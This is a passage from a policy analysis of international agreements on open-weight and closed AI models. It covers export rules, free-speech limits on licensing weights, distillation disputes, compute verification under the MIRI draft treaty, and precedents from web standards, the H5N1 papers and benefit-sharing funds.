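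Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 19 days after the interim duty began. The October reports named only DeepSeek and MiniMax, and it isn't publicly clear whether Moonshot registered first. Either way, the interim system has not stopped a top Chinese laboratory from publishing.

Governments have treated publication differently for different technologies. The American encryption rules of 1996 treated an upload as an export, while those of 2000 required only a notice. The United States now lets people publish most technology freely, but since 2020 it has kept controls on files ready for 3D-printing a gun, even when someone posts them online. Dutch authorities required a virologist to get a licence before sending his paper on bird flu to a journal. So governments can exclude dangerous files from the exemption without abolishing it.

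An AI agreement could adapt the American encryption notice, which takes almost no effort to send. Authors could send that notice at the moment of publication, which gave officials no time to act, so a useful notice for weights would have to arrive some weeks earlier, perhaps with test results. To treat closed developers the same way, the agreement could ask them for the same notice before they launch an API. Once an open-weight developer had complied, users could share the public weights without further permission.

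### Free-speech limits on licensing weights

The United States might not be able to commit to more than a notice requirement, because its constitution protects free speech and its courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, published on the law and security site Lawfare, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

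Bernstein's case is the best precedent for treating weights as speech, although the court withdrew its 1999 ruling. In 2000, another federal appeals court took a similar view of source code in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. Researchers study weights to learn how models work, and publishing the weights lets others check and build on a scientific result.

But the judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that programmers read source code, and said they were not deciding that all software was expressive. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion weights in that way. Weights arguably have more in common with a compiled program, which a computer runs and people seldom look at.

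A court could also decide that weights are partly speech and still allow some regulation. In 2001 an appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order addressed what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A rule based on a model's measured hacking ability would fit that reasoning fairly well, but one that let officials block any release they considered unwise would be much more like the rule Bernstein defeated.

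If weights did count as fully protected speech, a licensing system would need strong safeguards for applicants. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and justify any refusal, with prompt review by a court. Officials could probably meet those conditions when they had clear test results, but they would struggle if their evidence was secret or if they needed many months to judge a model.

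A treaty would not remove this constraint, because the US Constitution takes priority over treaties. American negotiators could agree to require licences for publication only on terms that US courts would accept. China has no comparable constraint, so the same clause might bind Chinese open-weight developers while an American developer challenged it in court.

Free-speech law protects open-weight developers more clearly than closed ones. Refusing to let someone publish looks like censorship, whereas limiting sales of a service to foreign customers looks more like ordinary trade regulation. A closed developer could argue that its model's answers are speech too, and American courts have not settled that either. A common test for all powerful models, however they are released, would probably be easier to defend than a licence aimed only at publication, because the government could say it was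 regulating a dangerous ability rather than publication.

### Distillation as a way around the controls

Controls on weights also miss distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a closed model's answers without moving the original weights. The American rule of 2025 would have controlled the original weights, but not the answers or the new model's weights once they were public. A developer could therefore have transferred an ability from a controlled model to a freely downloadable one without anyone breaking the export rule.

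The compute threshold would not have helped either. The hypothetical distilled model, at about a fifth of the EU's threshold, would reach only 2 per cent of the American one. China's top-ten test might catch such a model, because it measures ability rather than training. But China's draft does not restrict API access, so a foreign company could distil a closed Chinese model in the same way.

This became an open dispute between governments in 2026. MacCarthy says the industry campaigned for open models that summer in response to American officials' suggestions of export controls and other limits on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". According to The Next Web, on 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba,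 of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models.

Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks, according to a November Reuters report. They have a point, because developers everywhere use it and it isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic's terms of service restrict it when the aim is to build a competitor, so their complaint is strongest against companies that broke those terms, for example by hiding who they were.

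Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If it is the main reason, stopping it could lengthen the capability lag considerably and give defenders more time, but otherwise Chinese laboratories would soon recover most of the lost ground through their own research. An essay in Lawfare rejects the wider assumption behind such measures, that denying rivals access to American AI keeps the United States ahead.

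An agreement could forbid developers to distil each other's models without permission. The wording would be the same for everyone, but closed developers would have to do most of the detecting, by checking customers and watching their requests for suspicious patterns. Open-weight developers would gain little, since many of them let others train on their models freely. They would also face most of the accusations, because most of the companies Washington has accused publish weights.

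A more basic weakness of penalties after the fact is that they would not remove copies of a distilled model that people had already downloaded. The US government could sanction the company that distilled it, or argue that the new model is a product of American technology, as it does with some foreign-made chips. But under current American rules, the exemption for published technology would probably protect anyone who passed the copies on. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. For distillation, the most obvious chokepoint is the closed developer's API, where controls can apply before the answers are sent.

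## Checking compliance, and countries that stay outside

Safety tests, export licences and limits on release all depend on being able to check whether developers comply. Inspectors can learn more about an open-weight model than about a closed one, but less about how people use the open-weight one.

### What an inspector can check

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and measure what it can do. If American testers report that a Chinese model can break into a company's network, Chinese testers can repeat the experiment on the same file. They might still disagree, since results depend on how hard the testers try, but neither side has to rely on the other's report. In The Wire China, the AI-policy researcher Kristy Loke and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argue that such checks need no "blind trust or specialized infrastructure" between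 countries.

Anyone can examine an open-weight model once it is published, but that is too late to stop a dangerous release. Before publication, an open-weight developer's files are as private as a closed developer's, so inspectors need permission or a legal right to test them. An agreement could require the developer to give inspectors a digital fingerprint of the version they tested, which is a short code computed from the file. After publication, anyone could compute the code again to check whether the developer had released the same version. Outsiders couldn't do this for a closed model, because the file stays on the company's servers.

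Inspectors can learn much more about the use of a closed model than of an open-weight one. They can use the developer's logs to see how many accounts it has and what users requested, and to confirm that it closed an abuser's account on a particular day. But they need the developer's cooperation or a right to audit to see the logs, and they have to make sure the logs are complete. The logs also contain private requests from customers such as hospitals, which may not want a foreign official to read them. An outsider with an ordinary account learns far less, because the safeguards are on and the developer can change the model at any time.

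| What an inspector wants to know | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do without safeguards | Anyone can test it after publication | The developer has to help |
| Whether the released version is the tested one | Anyone can compare the files | The inspector needs access to the servers |
| How many people use it | Nobody knows | The developer's logs show accounts and requests |
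| Whether an abuser has lost access | Nobody can confirm it | Logs can show it, unless the abuser has a new account |
| How the developer trained it | Developer's records or data-centre checks | Developer's records or data-centre checks |

Developers of both open-weight and closed models may also use powerful models internally before releasing them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that there is no transparency if only the leading laboratories can tell whether safety standards still match their most advanced work. ARI wants these laboratories to send the US government confidential quarterly reports on how far they have automated their own AI research, and to report major changes within four business days. An agreement could apply the same reporting rules to open-weight and closed developers, with about the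 same burden on each.

### Checking the computers instead

Inspectors can rely less on developers' word if they check the chips. This treats open-weight and closed developers alike, since both need thousands of chips to train a leading model. The fullest plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who want to stop anyone from building AI that far exceeds humans at every mental task.

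Under the draft agreement, countries would register every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each cluster would have to be in a declared facility. Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared jobs to check that the operator had described them truthfully. They could also slow the connections between chips, because training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

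The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate how long a hidden cluster would need to reach that limit and how easily governments could find it:

| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easy it is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
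| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly quite difficult |

A cheat with 1,000 chips would therefore have a reasonable chance of crossing the limit before anyone noticed. But it would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, so it could much more easily copy the models of 2025 than overtake today's leaders. There may be plenty of chips to hide, since the MIRI researchers think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025.

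Checking chips reveals less about people who run downloaded models than about companies that serve popular closed models, whose large data centres are much easier to find. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, slightly more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory in 16 H100s, so anyone holding all the weights in chip memory would need a cluster large enough to register. But they could avoid this by compressing the weights further, and many open-weight models are far smaller. Gomes notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them.

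The draft also lets a country ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But an executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus. Its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services and by protecting whistleblowers.

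### What one defector can do

Nobody can recall published weights, so a single release would make a banned model permanently available worldwide. An agreement that limits publication therefore works only if every developer capable of building the model keeps its weights private.

Suppose that ten developers could each build a banned model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of publishing one in a given year. (All the chances in this example are invented.) If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one publishes is:

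*1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40*

Even with each developer 95 per cent likely to comply, the chance of a release would be about 40 per cent in the first year and 92 per cent over five years.

| Yearly chance for each developer | Chance of at least one release in a year |
|---|---|
| Ten at 5% | 40% |
| Ten at 1% | 10% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 30% | 36% |
| Nine at 0%, one at 30% | 30% |
| Nine at 1%, one at 15% | 22% |

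In the third case, the overall risk would fall from 36 to 30 per cent if the nine careful developers complied perfectly, but to 22 per cent if the risk from the reckless one were halved. Negotiators should therefore probably spend more effort on winning over one reluctant developer than on tightening the rules for those who already intend to comply.

The developers' decisions may not be independent. Developers in the same country answer to the same government, so one decision in Beijing could change the chance of a release by every Chinese developer. If all ten developers always acted together, the yearly chance of a release would be only 5 per cent, but all ten would publish when it happened. If each developer instead published only when no other had, to win the attention that goes to the first, the chance could be as high as 50 per cent.

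Developers also affect how likely others are to release their weights. A developer that expects a rival to publish has less reason to hold back, while a heavy penalty for the first offender might deter the rest. Even a closed developer can become the source of a release if someone steals its weights and posts them.

The number of capable developers will not stay at ten. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of its previous level. At that rate, a developer would need about a twenty-seventh as much computing after three years, so many more could build the banned model.

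The Non-Proliferation Treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available to everyone, which a country that builds a bomb does not do.

An agreement can still gain time if the countries outside it are far behind. The MIRI researchers guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, but that if China paused too, it might take a couple of years for anyone else to catch up. Most of the leading developers are in those two countries, so an agreement between them would cover nearly everyone who could publish a leading model today.

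### How proposed treaties treat publication

The MIRI draft is meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model, and none of its articles forbids developers to publish weights. If no one could train dangerous models, it would matter less whether developers published the permitted ones. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The same rules would apply whether a developer planned to release the model openly or sell access to it.

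Scher and colleagues accept that it isn't feasible to stop people from using weights that are already public. For models that exist before the agreement, they would ban further training above 10²³ operations, to prevent large improvements. The ban wouldn't stop people from removing safeguards. Retraining a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on 300 million tokens of dangerous text would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than 1 per cent of the reporting threshold.

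The draft would also be less neutral in effect than in wording. It would let companies keep running their existing models but forbid anyone to train new ones on the same scale. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by a few months, and that gap could become permanent. The leading closed developers could keep selling models that open-weight developers were not allowed to match. Open-weight models could catch up only if a closed developer chose to publish its weights, which the draft would not prevent.

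*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, July 2026) looks at how such an agreement should end. The paper assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a similar limit on training, that less capable countries remain outside, and that countries comply mainly to protect their reputations. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveys, including those on nuclear arms, warships and the ozone layer, defines when its purpose has been achieved and its restrictions can end.

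Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the members couldn't agree on these by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. A country could leave early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre has taken. This would give the others some chance to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

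The paper doesn't discuss publishing weights, and publication would make its exit rules riskier. If members raised the limit and found a year later that the newly permitted models were dangerous, they could lower it again and order closed developers to withdraw those models. But any weights published in the meantime would stay public. Members might therefore want to raise the limit for training first, and permit publication at the new level only after some experience with closed use. That would be safer, but open-weight developers would always have to wait longer.

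A country could also leave the agreement and then publish its model weights, which rejoining later would not undo. The MIRI draft requires a year's notice and would make a departing country hand over or disable its large chip clusters, but the country could keep copies of its weights.

Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic about verification. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, published by Just Security, they argue that governments can restrict both the development and deployment of advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. Their argument about development should apply about equally to open-weight and closed models, since auditors can examine training before either kind is released. Their argument about deployment is much stronger for closed models, whose developers have servers and logs to audit. With open-weight models, an auditor could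 check the decision to publish and the companies that host the model, but not private use.

It isn't clear that verification is the best basis for a treaty. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare it with stopping the technology from spreading and with giving one international body a monopoly, and conclude that it is too soon to tell which is most feasible. The choice matters a great deal to open-weight developers, because only a treaty based on verification would leave much room for publishing powerful models. Preventing the spread of dangerous models would mean forbidding publication above some level, and an international monopoly would presumably keep its weights private.

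### Whether to start with open weights

Loke and Casper think open-weight models are a good first subject for American and Chinese cooperation. These models are easy to inspect, and they matter to both governments. The US AI Action Plan supports them as a source of innovation, and China has made them central to its industrial strategy. A serious incident could turn the public in both countries against open models, so both governments have a reason to prevent one. The models also cross borders so easily that neither country can manage the risks alone.

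China and the United States have already done some of the same work separately. In 2025, China's internet regulator urged open-model developers to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a think tank linked to the government tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. In the United States, CAISI has tested DeepSeek's models. Loke and Casper suggest starting with a technical working group, which could later write shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. The MIRI researchers similarly suggest standards on open weights and testing, but with a narrower scope that covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

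Loke and Casper acknowledge that the American and Chinese governments might each use safety standards against the other. China values open weights partly because they reduce the effect of American chip controls, and some American officials dislike them for the same reason. A standard that seemed technical to American officials could therefore look to Chinese officials like an attempt to hold back Chinese companies.

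Tests of dangerous abilities are also sensitive. A good biology test can reveal which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and the US government keeps its own test of hacking ability classified. The two countries might have to share general methods and results without sharing the questions, which would make it harder for each to reproduce the other's findings.

A more basic objection is that starting with open weights would leave the most capable models until later. Loke and Casper expect the talks to extend eventually to limits for both kinds of model, but if talks stalled after the first stage, only open-weight developers would have international standards to meet. The governments could reduce that risk by agreeing from the start on danger levels that apply to every model, and using open-weight models first to develop the tests. The working group seems worth trying on those terms, because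 it would need few resources and would give both sides practice in checking each other's results.

### Enforcement against outsiders

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask in *Where the Weight Lies* whether governments could implement a ban on open-weight models. Governments have several tools, but most act on companies and hardware rather than on files, so they work best before a model's weights are published.

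Members could order hosting sites within their borders to remove a banned model. This would inconvenience many users, since Chinese models make up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to Loke and Casper. But China already blocks Hugging Face, so users there would lose nothing, and people elsewhere could switch to a Chinese hosting site.

*Cloud companies* could refuse to run the model. Gomes cites a 2024 count of places where public cloud companies offer AI chips, which found 49 in the United States and China and 52 elsewhere. An agreement between the two countries would therefore cover just under half, although American companies also own many of the data centres abroad. The MIRI draft would go further if necessary and stop non-members from renting members' chips or using members' models through APIs. Cutting off API access might backfire, because it would give non-members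 another reason to want open weights.

Chips give members much more influence over an outsider that wants to train its own model. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing power in 2025, and China about 15 per cent. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The MIRI draft would normally bar members from selling any AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would also reward countries for joining.

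Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model under American chip restrictions, which supports this view. Smuggling also weakens the controls. In 2025 the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips. Still, a small country outside the agreement, facing restrictions from both the United States and China, would be in a much worse position than DeepSeek, which had the support of a large domestic industry. Chip controls could delay such a country considerably, but they would do little to stop people from running existing models.

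Gomes proposes building checks into the chips themselves, so that open-weight developers could keep publishing weights widely while the hardware limited dangerous uses. An international body somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would oversee the system. The necessary chips are not ready, however. The MIRI researchers estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and older chips without the checks would remain in use after that.

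*Trade measures* work on any developer that wants to do business in member countries. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* that governments should handle the risks of Chinese models through mandatory safety testing, as they would for any other model. Members could deny market access to any developer that refused the tests, whatever its nationality and whether its models were open-weight or closed. Moonshot would have a lot to lose because it sells API access and charges large hosting companies, but a state-funded laboratory that gave its model away and sold nothing abroad would have much less to lose.

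Penalties also need to be proportionate. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, says the United States has no trusted, standard way to evaluate the security risks of advanced models, and no measured response when it finds a problem. The June order against Anthropic's models ended up cutting off every customer. An agreement could set out smaller steps for closed models, such as restricting one ability or one group of users while tests continue. Similar steps for an open-weight model, such as delaying publication or releasing a less capable version first, are possible only while the weights are private.

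If sanctions failed, the MIRI draft would allow members to sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Threatening a nuclear-armed country in this way would risk war. Even a successful attack could stop the training but not destroy weights that the developer had already copied elsewhere.

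## How standards bodies and health treaties handled similar splits

Negotiators in other fields have had to write one rule for both people who give their work away and people who keep control of it. Engineers argued over whether web standards could include patented technology, virologists over whether to publish research on a dangerous flu virus, and governments over who should profit from freely available genetic data. Among these cases, the treaties worked best where someone still controlled something others needed, and open-weight developers give up that kind of control when they release a model.

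### Fees that free software could not pay

A technical standard describes how products must work to be compatible, so that any browser can display any web page, for example. If a company holds a patent on something the standard requires, everyone who follows the standard needs that company's permission. Many standards bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), let the company charge for permission if the terms are "reasonable and non-discriminatory" (RAND).

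A patent fee can be the same for everyone and still be impossible for some to pay. Suppose a patent holder charges 50 cents a copy. A company that sells a million copies of a program at $40 each owes $500,000 on $40 million in sales. Volunteers who give away a million copies owe the same amount but have no sales to pay it from. They also can't count the copies that users make for each other. The GNU General Public License, which covers Linux and much other free software, adds a legal obstacle by forbidding people to distribute a program if a patent licence would stop recipients from passing it on without paying.

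Open-weight developers have much the same difficulty with a duty to cut off abusers.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes the main standards for web pages, came close to allowing such fees. In August 2001, after almost two years of work, W3C (2001) published a draft patent policy that would have let each working group choose between royalty-free and RAND licensing. The public comment list received more than 1,500 messages in October alone. W3C's *Public Issues for Patent Policy Framework of 20010816* (2001) groups the main objections, which included discrimination, a fragmented web and the prediction that nobody would implement standards that carried fees.

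The prediction probably worried the consortium most, because a standard that nobody uses is worthless. In Slashdot's *W3C's RAND Point Man Responds*, the consortium's lead on patents accepted that having no open-source versions at all would affect how widely people used a standard. He also said that the IETF, another internet standards body, won't advance a standard very far unless the fees are low enough to allow broad use. In effect, the IETF was judging fees by whether they allowed broad use rather than by whether everyone paid the same.

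W3C dropped the fee-paying option in February 2002, though Internet News' *W3C Removes RAND From Patent Policy* reported that the working group was still considering whether to allow fees in some form. The final policy took effect in 2004, with the stated goal that anyone can implement the consortium's standards royalty-free (full text in W3C (2004)). According to W3C (2003), the main change was that participants now had a duty to license their patents, where before there had only been an expectation that the results would be free.

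The duty on patent holders was limited. A company gave up fees only on patents essential to a standard it had helped to write, and it could still use those patents to defend itself if sued. It could also exclude particular patents if it said so early. Internet News' *W3C Publishes Patent Policy Draft* gives the deadline as 90 days after the first public draft of a standard, which the final policy extended to 150. An advisory group would then look for a way around the patent, and could recommend removing the feature or stopping work on the standard.

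Both camps kept working on web standards, including Microsoft and Apple, which sell proprietary software, and Mozilla, which gives its browser away. The patent policy can't be the only reason they stayed, because these companies needed the web whatever its patent rules were. The policy also couldn't bind companies that took no part. In 2003 a jury ordered Microsoft to pay $521 million to Eolas, a small outside firm with a patent on running programs inside web pages.

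W3C kept both camps involved by choosing a condition that the more constrained one could meet, and patent holders lost royalties as a result. An AI agreement could do the same for duties such as testing before release, which both open-weight and closed developers can carry out. This approach would work poorly for monitoring, because if negotiators dropped every duty that open-weight developers can't perform, closed developers would save money and the public would lose a working safeguard.

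Sometimes a third party can pay instead. In 2013 the network-equipment company Cisco offered to cover the patent fees on a common video format so that Mozilla's Firefox browser could use it. The offer covered only the ready-made program that Cisco distributed, not versions that others built from modified code. A government institute that tested models for small open-weight developers would face the same limit, because its results would not apply to altered copies of those models.

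### Two standards for the same documents

For office documents, ISO and IEC instead approved two rival standards. In 2006 they approved the OpenDocument Format (ODF), which the free office suite OpenOffice used. Microsoft, whose Office programs dominated the market, then put forward its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML), through the industry body Ecma. The OOXML specification ran to more than 6,000 pages.

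OOXML failed its first international ballot in September 2007. It needed approval from two-thirds of the national bodies with full voting rights and got 53 per cent. After changes to the text, it passed the following spring with 75 per cent. Critics accused Microsoft of packing national committees with its business partners, and Sweden's standards institute had cancelled its vote because of an irregularity. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the result, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals.

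The procedure was formally neutral, since either side could submit a format and win approval with enough votes, but it favoured whoever could afford to take part in dozens of national committees. Large AI companies would have the same advantage in writing international safety standards. The volunteers and university groups who publish many smaller open-weight models would struggle to send anyone.

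Approving both formats kept both camps in the standards process. Microsoft added support for ODF to Office in 2009, and free office suites learned to open OOXML files. Governments could still choose between the formats, as the British government did in 2014 when it picked ODF for sharing editable documents. Most of the burden fell on users, who had to convert files between two formats that did the same job and often lost some of the layout.

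Two parallel AI standards, one for open-weight models and one for closed models, would be just as easy for both camps to accept. But while a badly converted document inconveniences the person who opens it, a safety standard that is too weak may harm people who have never used either kind of model. Developers could also choose their form of release to get the easier standard. Parallel standards therefore seem reasonable for matters such as the format of a test report, but risky for the level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back.

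### The bird-flu papers

In late 2011 two teams of virologists submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu, which rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. Kawaoka's virus was the less alarming of the two. It was a hybrid with genes from another flu virus, and it killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*.

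The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed both papers before publication. In December it recommended that the journals leave out key details, because someone might use them to make and release a dangerous virus. Under this early form of gated release, selected scientists would still have received the full versions (National Geographic, *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*).

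The plan didn't last. In February 2012 a panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) supported full publication, as MDedge reported. Officials had also found it very hard to set up a system for sharing the details only with approved scientists. They would have had to decide who qualified, under which country's law, and what would happen if a recipient passed the details on.

The board met again in March to consider revised versions with additional data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. On Fouchier's paper, members who had read the same manuscript and heard the same evidence disagreed about whether it was safe to publish, and the board voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions after further revision. An international panel ruling on a powerful open-weight model should expect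 similar splits, and its rules would have to state how large a majority it needs to stop a release.

A new government policy also influenced the board. The Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012) describes the policy as requiring officials to consider possible misuse when they evaluate current and future research, including work on H5N1. That would let them spot a problem while an experiment was still a proposal. The policy applied only to federally funded research, so the government could enforce it through its funding. Leading AI companies mostly don't depend on government grants, so a similar review before training would have to be required by law. Open-weight and closed developers could comply equally well, since neither has released anything at that stage.

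In January 2012, 39 flu scientists also announced a voluntary 60-day pause in this kind of work, which ended up lasting a year. Most of the leading people in their small field knew each other, and nobody was about to lose customers by waiting, whereas AI developers have much more money at stake.

### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also decided that sending Fouchier's paper to the American journal *Science* would be an export of controlled technology. European export rules, like the Wassenaar lists they draw on, exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain, but the government said that neither exemption covered the paper. Fouchier applied for an export licence under protest in April 2012 and received it within days. *Science* published the paper in June, a month after *Nature* published Kawaoka's.

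His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court over whether he had needed a licence. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem sided with the government. It read both exemptions narrowly, holding that the work was not purely basic research because it had a practical aim, and was not already public because it contained new steps.

In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside without deciding the main question. It held that Erasmus had received the licence it asked for and so had nothing left to gain from the case. The dispute therefore left no binding answer on when a European scientist needs an export licence to publish.

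The Dutch case is the closest known precedent for licensing the first publication of weights. A democratic government required a licence to publish research, and the requirement survived its first challenge in court. The case did not test whether a government could refuse a licence, because the Dutch authorities approved the paper almost at once. A refusal would also have stopped only one of the two papers, since Kawaoka published without a Dutch licence. A country that licensed open weights on its own would have the same problem with equally capable developers elsewhere.

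### A paper is a recipe, and weights are the finished tool

The bird-flu comparison is weakest on what a person still needs before they can misuse the published material. A reader who wanted to misuse Fouchier's methods would still have needed a laboratory, the original virus, months of work and considerable skill, whereas model weights work as soon as someone copies them onto a suitable computer. A regulator who misjudges a paper may have months or years to react, and may be able to stop an attacker at the laboratory stage, but weights could be misused on the day they are released.

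The contrast is a little weaker for a model as large as Kimi K3, because few people own the chips to run it. But others can rent the chips by the hour, and nobody could rent a high-security virus laboratory that way.

Models are also harder to redact than papers. An editor can remove a page of methods from a paper and leave the finding intact, but no one can remove a subject from a finished model as cleanly. The nearest equivalent is filtering the training data, which a developer has to do before training.

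In one respect, though, withholding weights harms science less than withholding the methods from a flu paper. Without its methods, a flu paper was of little use to other scientists. An AI developer can publish its research findings, test results and even training methods while keeping the weights private. Other scientists would be unable to examine the model directly, which matters a great deal for some safety research, but they would still learn much of what the developer had discovered.

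### Open genetic data and the Cali Fund

The Convention on Biological Diversity dealt with a split over money rather than danger. Under the convention and a later protocol, a company that wants a plant from another country may need that country's consent and may have to share what it earns. But scientists now put the genetic sequences of many plants, animals and microbes in public databases. A company can often download the sequence instead of obtaining the plant, so it needs no consent and owes nothing.

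Countries rich in wildlife wanted a share of the profits made from genetic sequence data, while researchers and companies wanted the data to stay free because tracking every download would slow their work. At a summit in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, governments left the data open and created a fund for companies that profit from it to pay into. The rate is 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue, which are equal for a company with a 10 per cent profit margin. Mongabay (2024) calculated that Moderna would have owed $30 million on $30 billion of COVID-19 vaccine sales.

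The governments wrote that companies "should" pay, and nearly all have chosen not to. By 20 October 2026 the Cali Fund had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The money came from three small companies, one of them an AI firm, and two others had pledged another $3,571. The fund's designers had suggested it might raise $1 billion a year.

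Companies have fairly ordinary reasons not to pay into the fund. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told the newspaper that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. An adviser at another organisation knew of no country that had passed, or even proposed, a law to encourage payments. Companies also want to know that national authorities will accept a certificate from the fund, so that they don't have to pay twice.

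The drug industry's objections are more fundamental. Its international federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use genetic data to discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules of the UN's Nature Fund* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the federation lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The industry has an interest in paying less, but part of its complaint is reasonable, because a charge on total revenue includes revenue from products that used no sequence data. Charging only for products that did use it would be fairer, but someone would have to trace the data through years of research.

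Governments were still arguing about this at their next summit, in Yerevan in October 2026. The summit's president asked ministers in a letter, the COP17 Presidency's *Ministerial Consultation*, whether companies should be able to pay only on relevant products. The draft decision in CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* kept the existing rates for the time being and referred the question to a working group, which would report to the next summit in 2028. It would also have allowed temporary certificates, and early payouts if the fund reached $150 million, more than 20,000 times what it held.

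Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) says that countries approved all the major negotiating texts in Yerevan, so the mechanism survives, though it is still unfinished. There is little sign yet that the funding will come.

An AI version of the fund might charge companies that profit from free model weights and spend the proceeds on safety testing. The Cali experience suggests that a voluntary charge would raise almost nothing. Licences look like a more promising way to collect the charge, at least from large firms, because a developer such as Moonshot can identify the big companies that host its models and sue them.

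Even a well-funded profit-sharing scheme would deal with only part of the dispute over open weights. It would compensate people for what they have provided, but it would not stop a criminal who downloads the weights, pays no one and has no revenue to tax.

### Virus samples in return for vaccines

Companies have been more willing to share benefits when countries controlled something the companies needed. In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of its H5N1 viruses to WHO's laboratories, complaining that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. After four years of negotiation, WHO's members agreed on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic, and manufacturers that use the laboratory network together contribute about $28 million a year. Companies that receive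 samples also sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in a pandemic.

WHO's members are now trying to extend this exchange to other diseases. In May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which is legally binding on countries that join, but they left the rules on sharing pathogens to an annex. Countries can't start joining until the annex is ready. In May 2026 the members missed their deadline for the annex and gave themselves another year.

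| Arrangement | What countries share | What companies give | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu framework, 2011 | Virus samples | Yearly payments, and products promised by contract | In operation |
| Cali Fund, 2024 | Sequence data that is already public | A voluntary share of profits or revenue | $7,085 received by October |
| Pandemic Agreement annex | Samples and sequence data | Vaccines, tests and treatments | Unfinished, and due in May 2027 |

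*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the two main proposals for the annex, one from the Africa Group and one from the European Union. Both include a network of laboratories, existing sequence databases and binding contracts with companies. They differ on where samples and data should be held, what conditions users must accept, and when a company's obligations begin.

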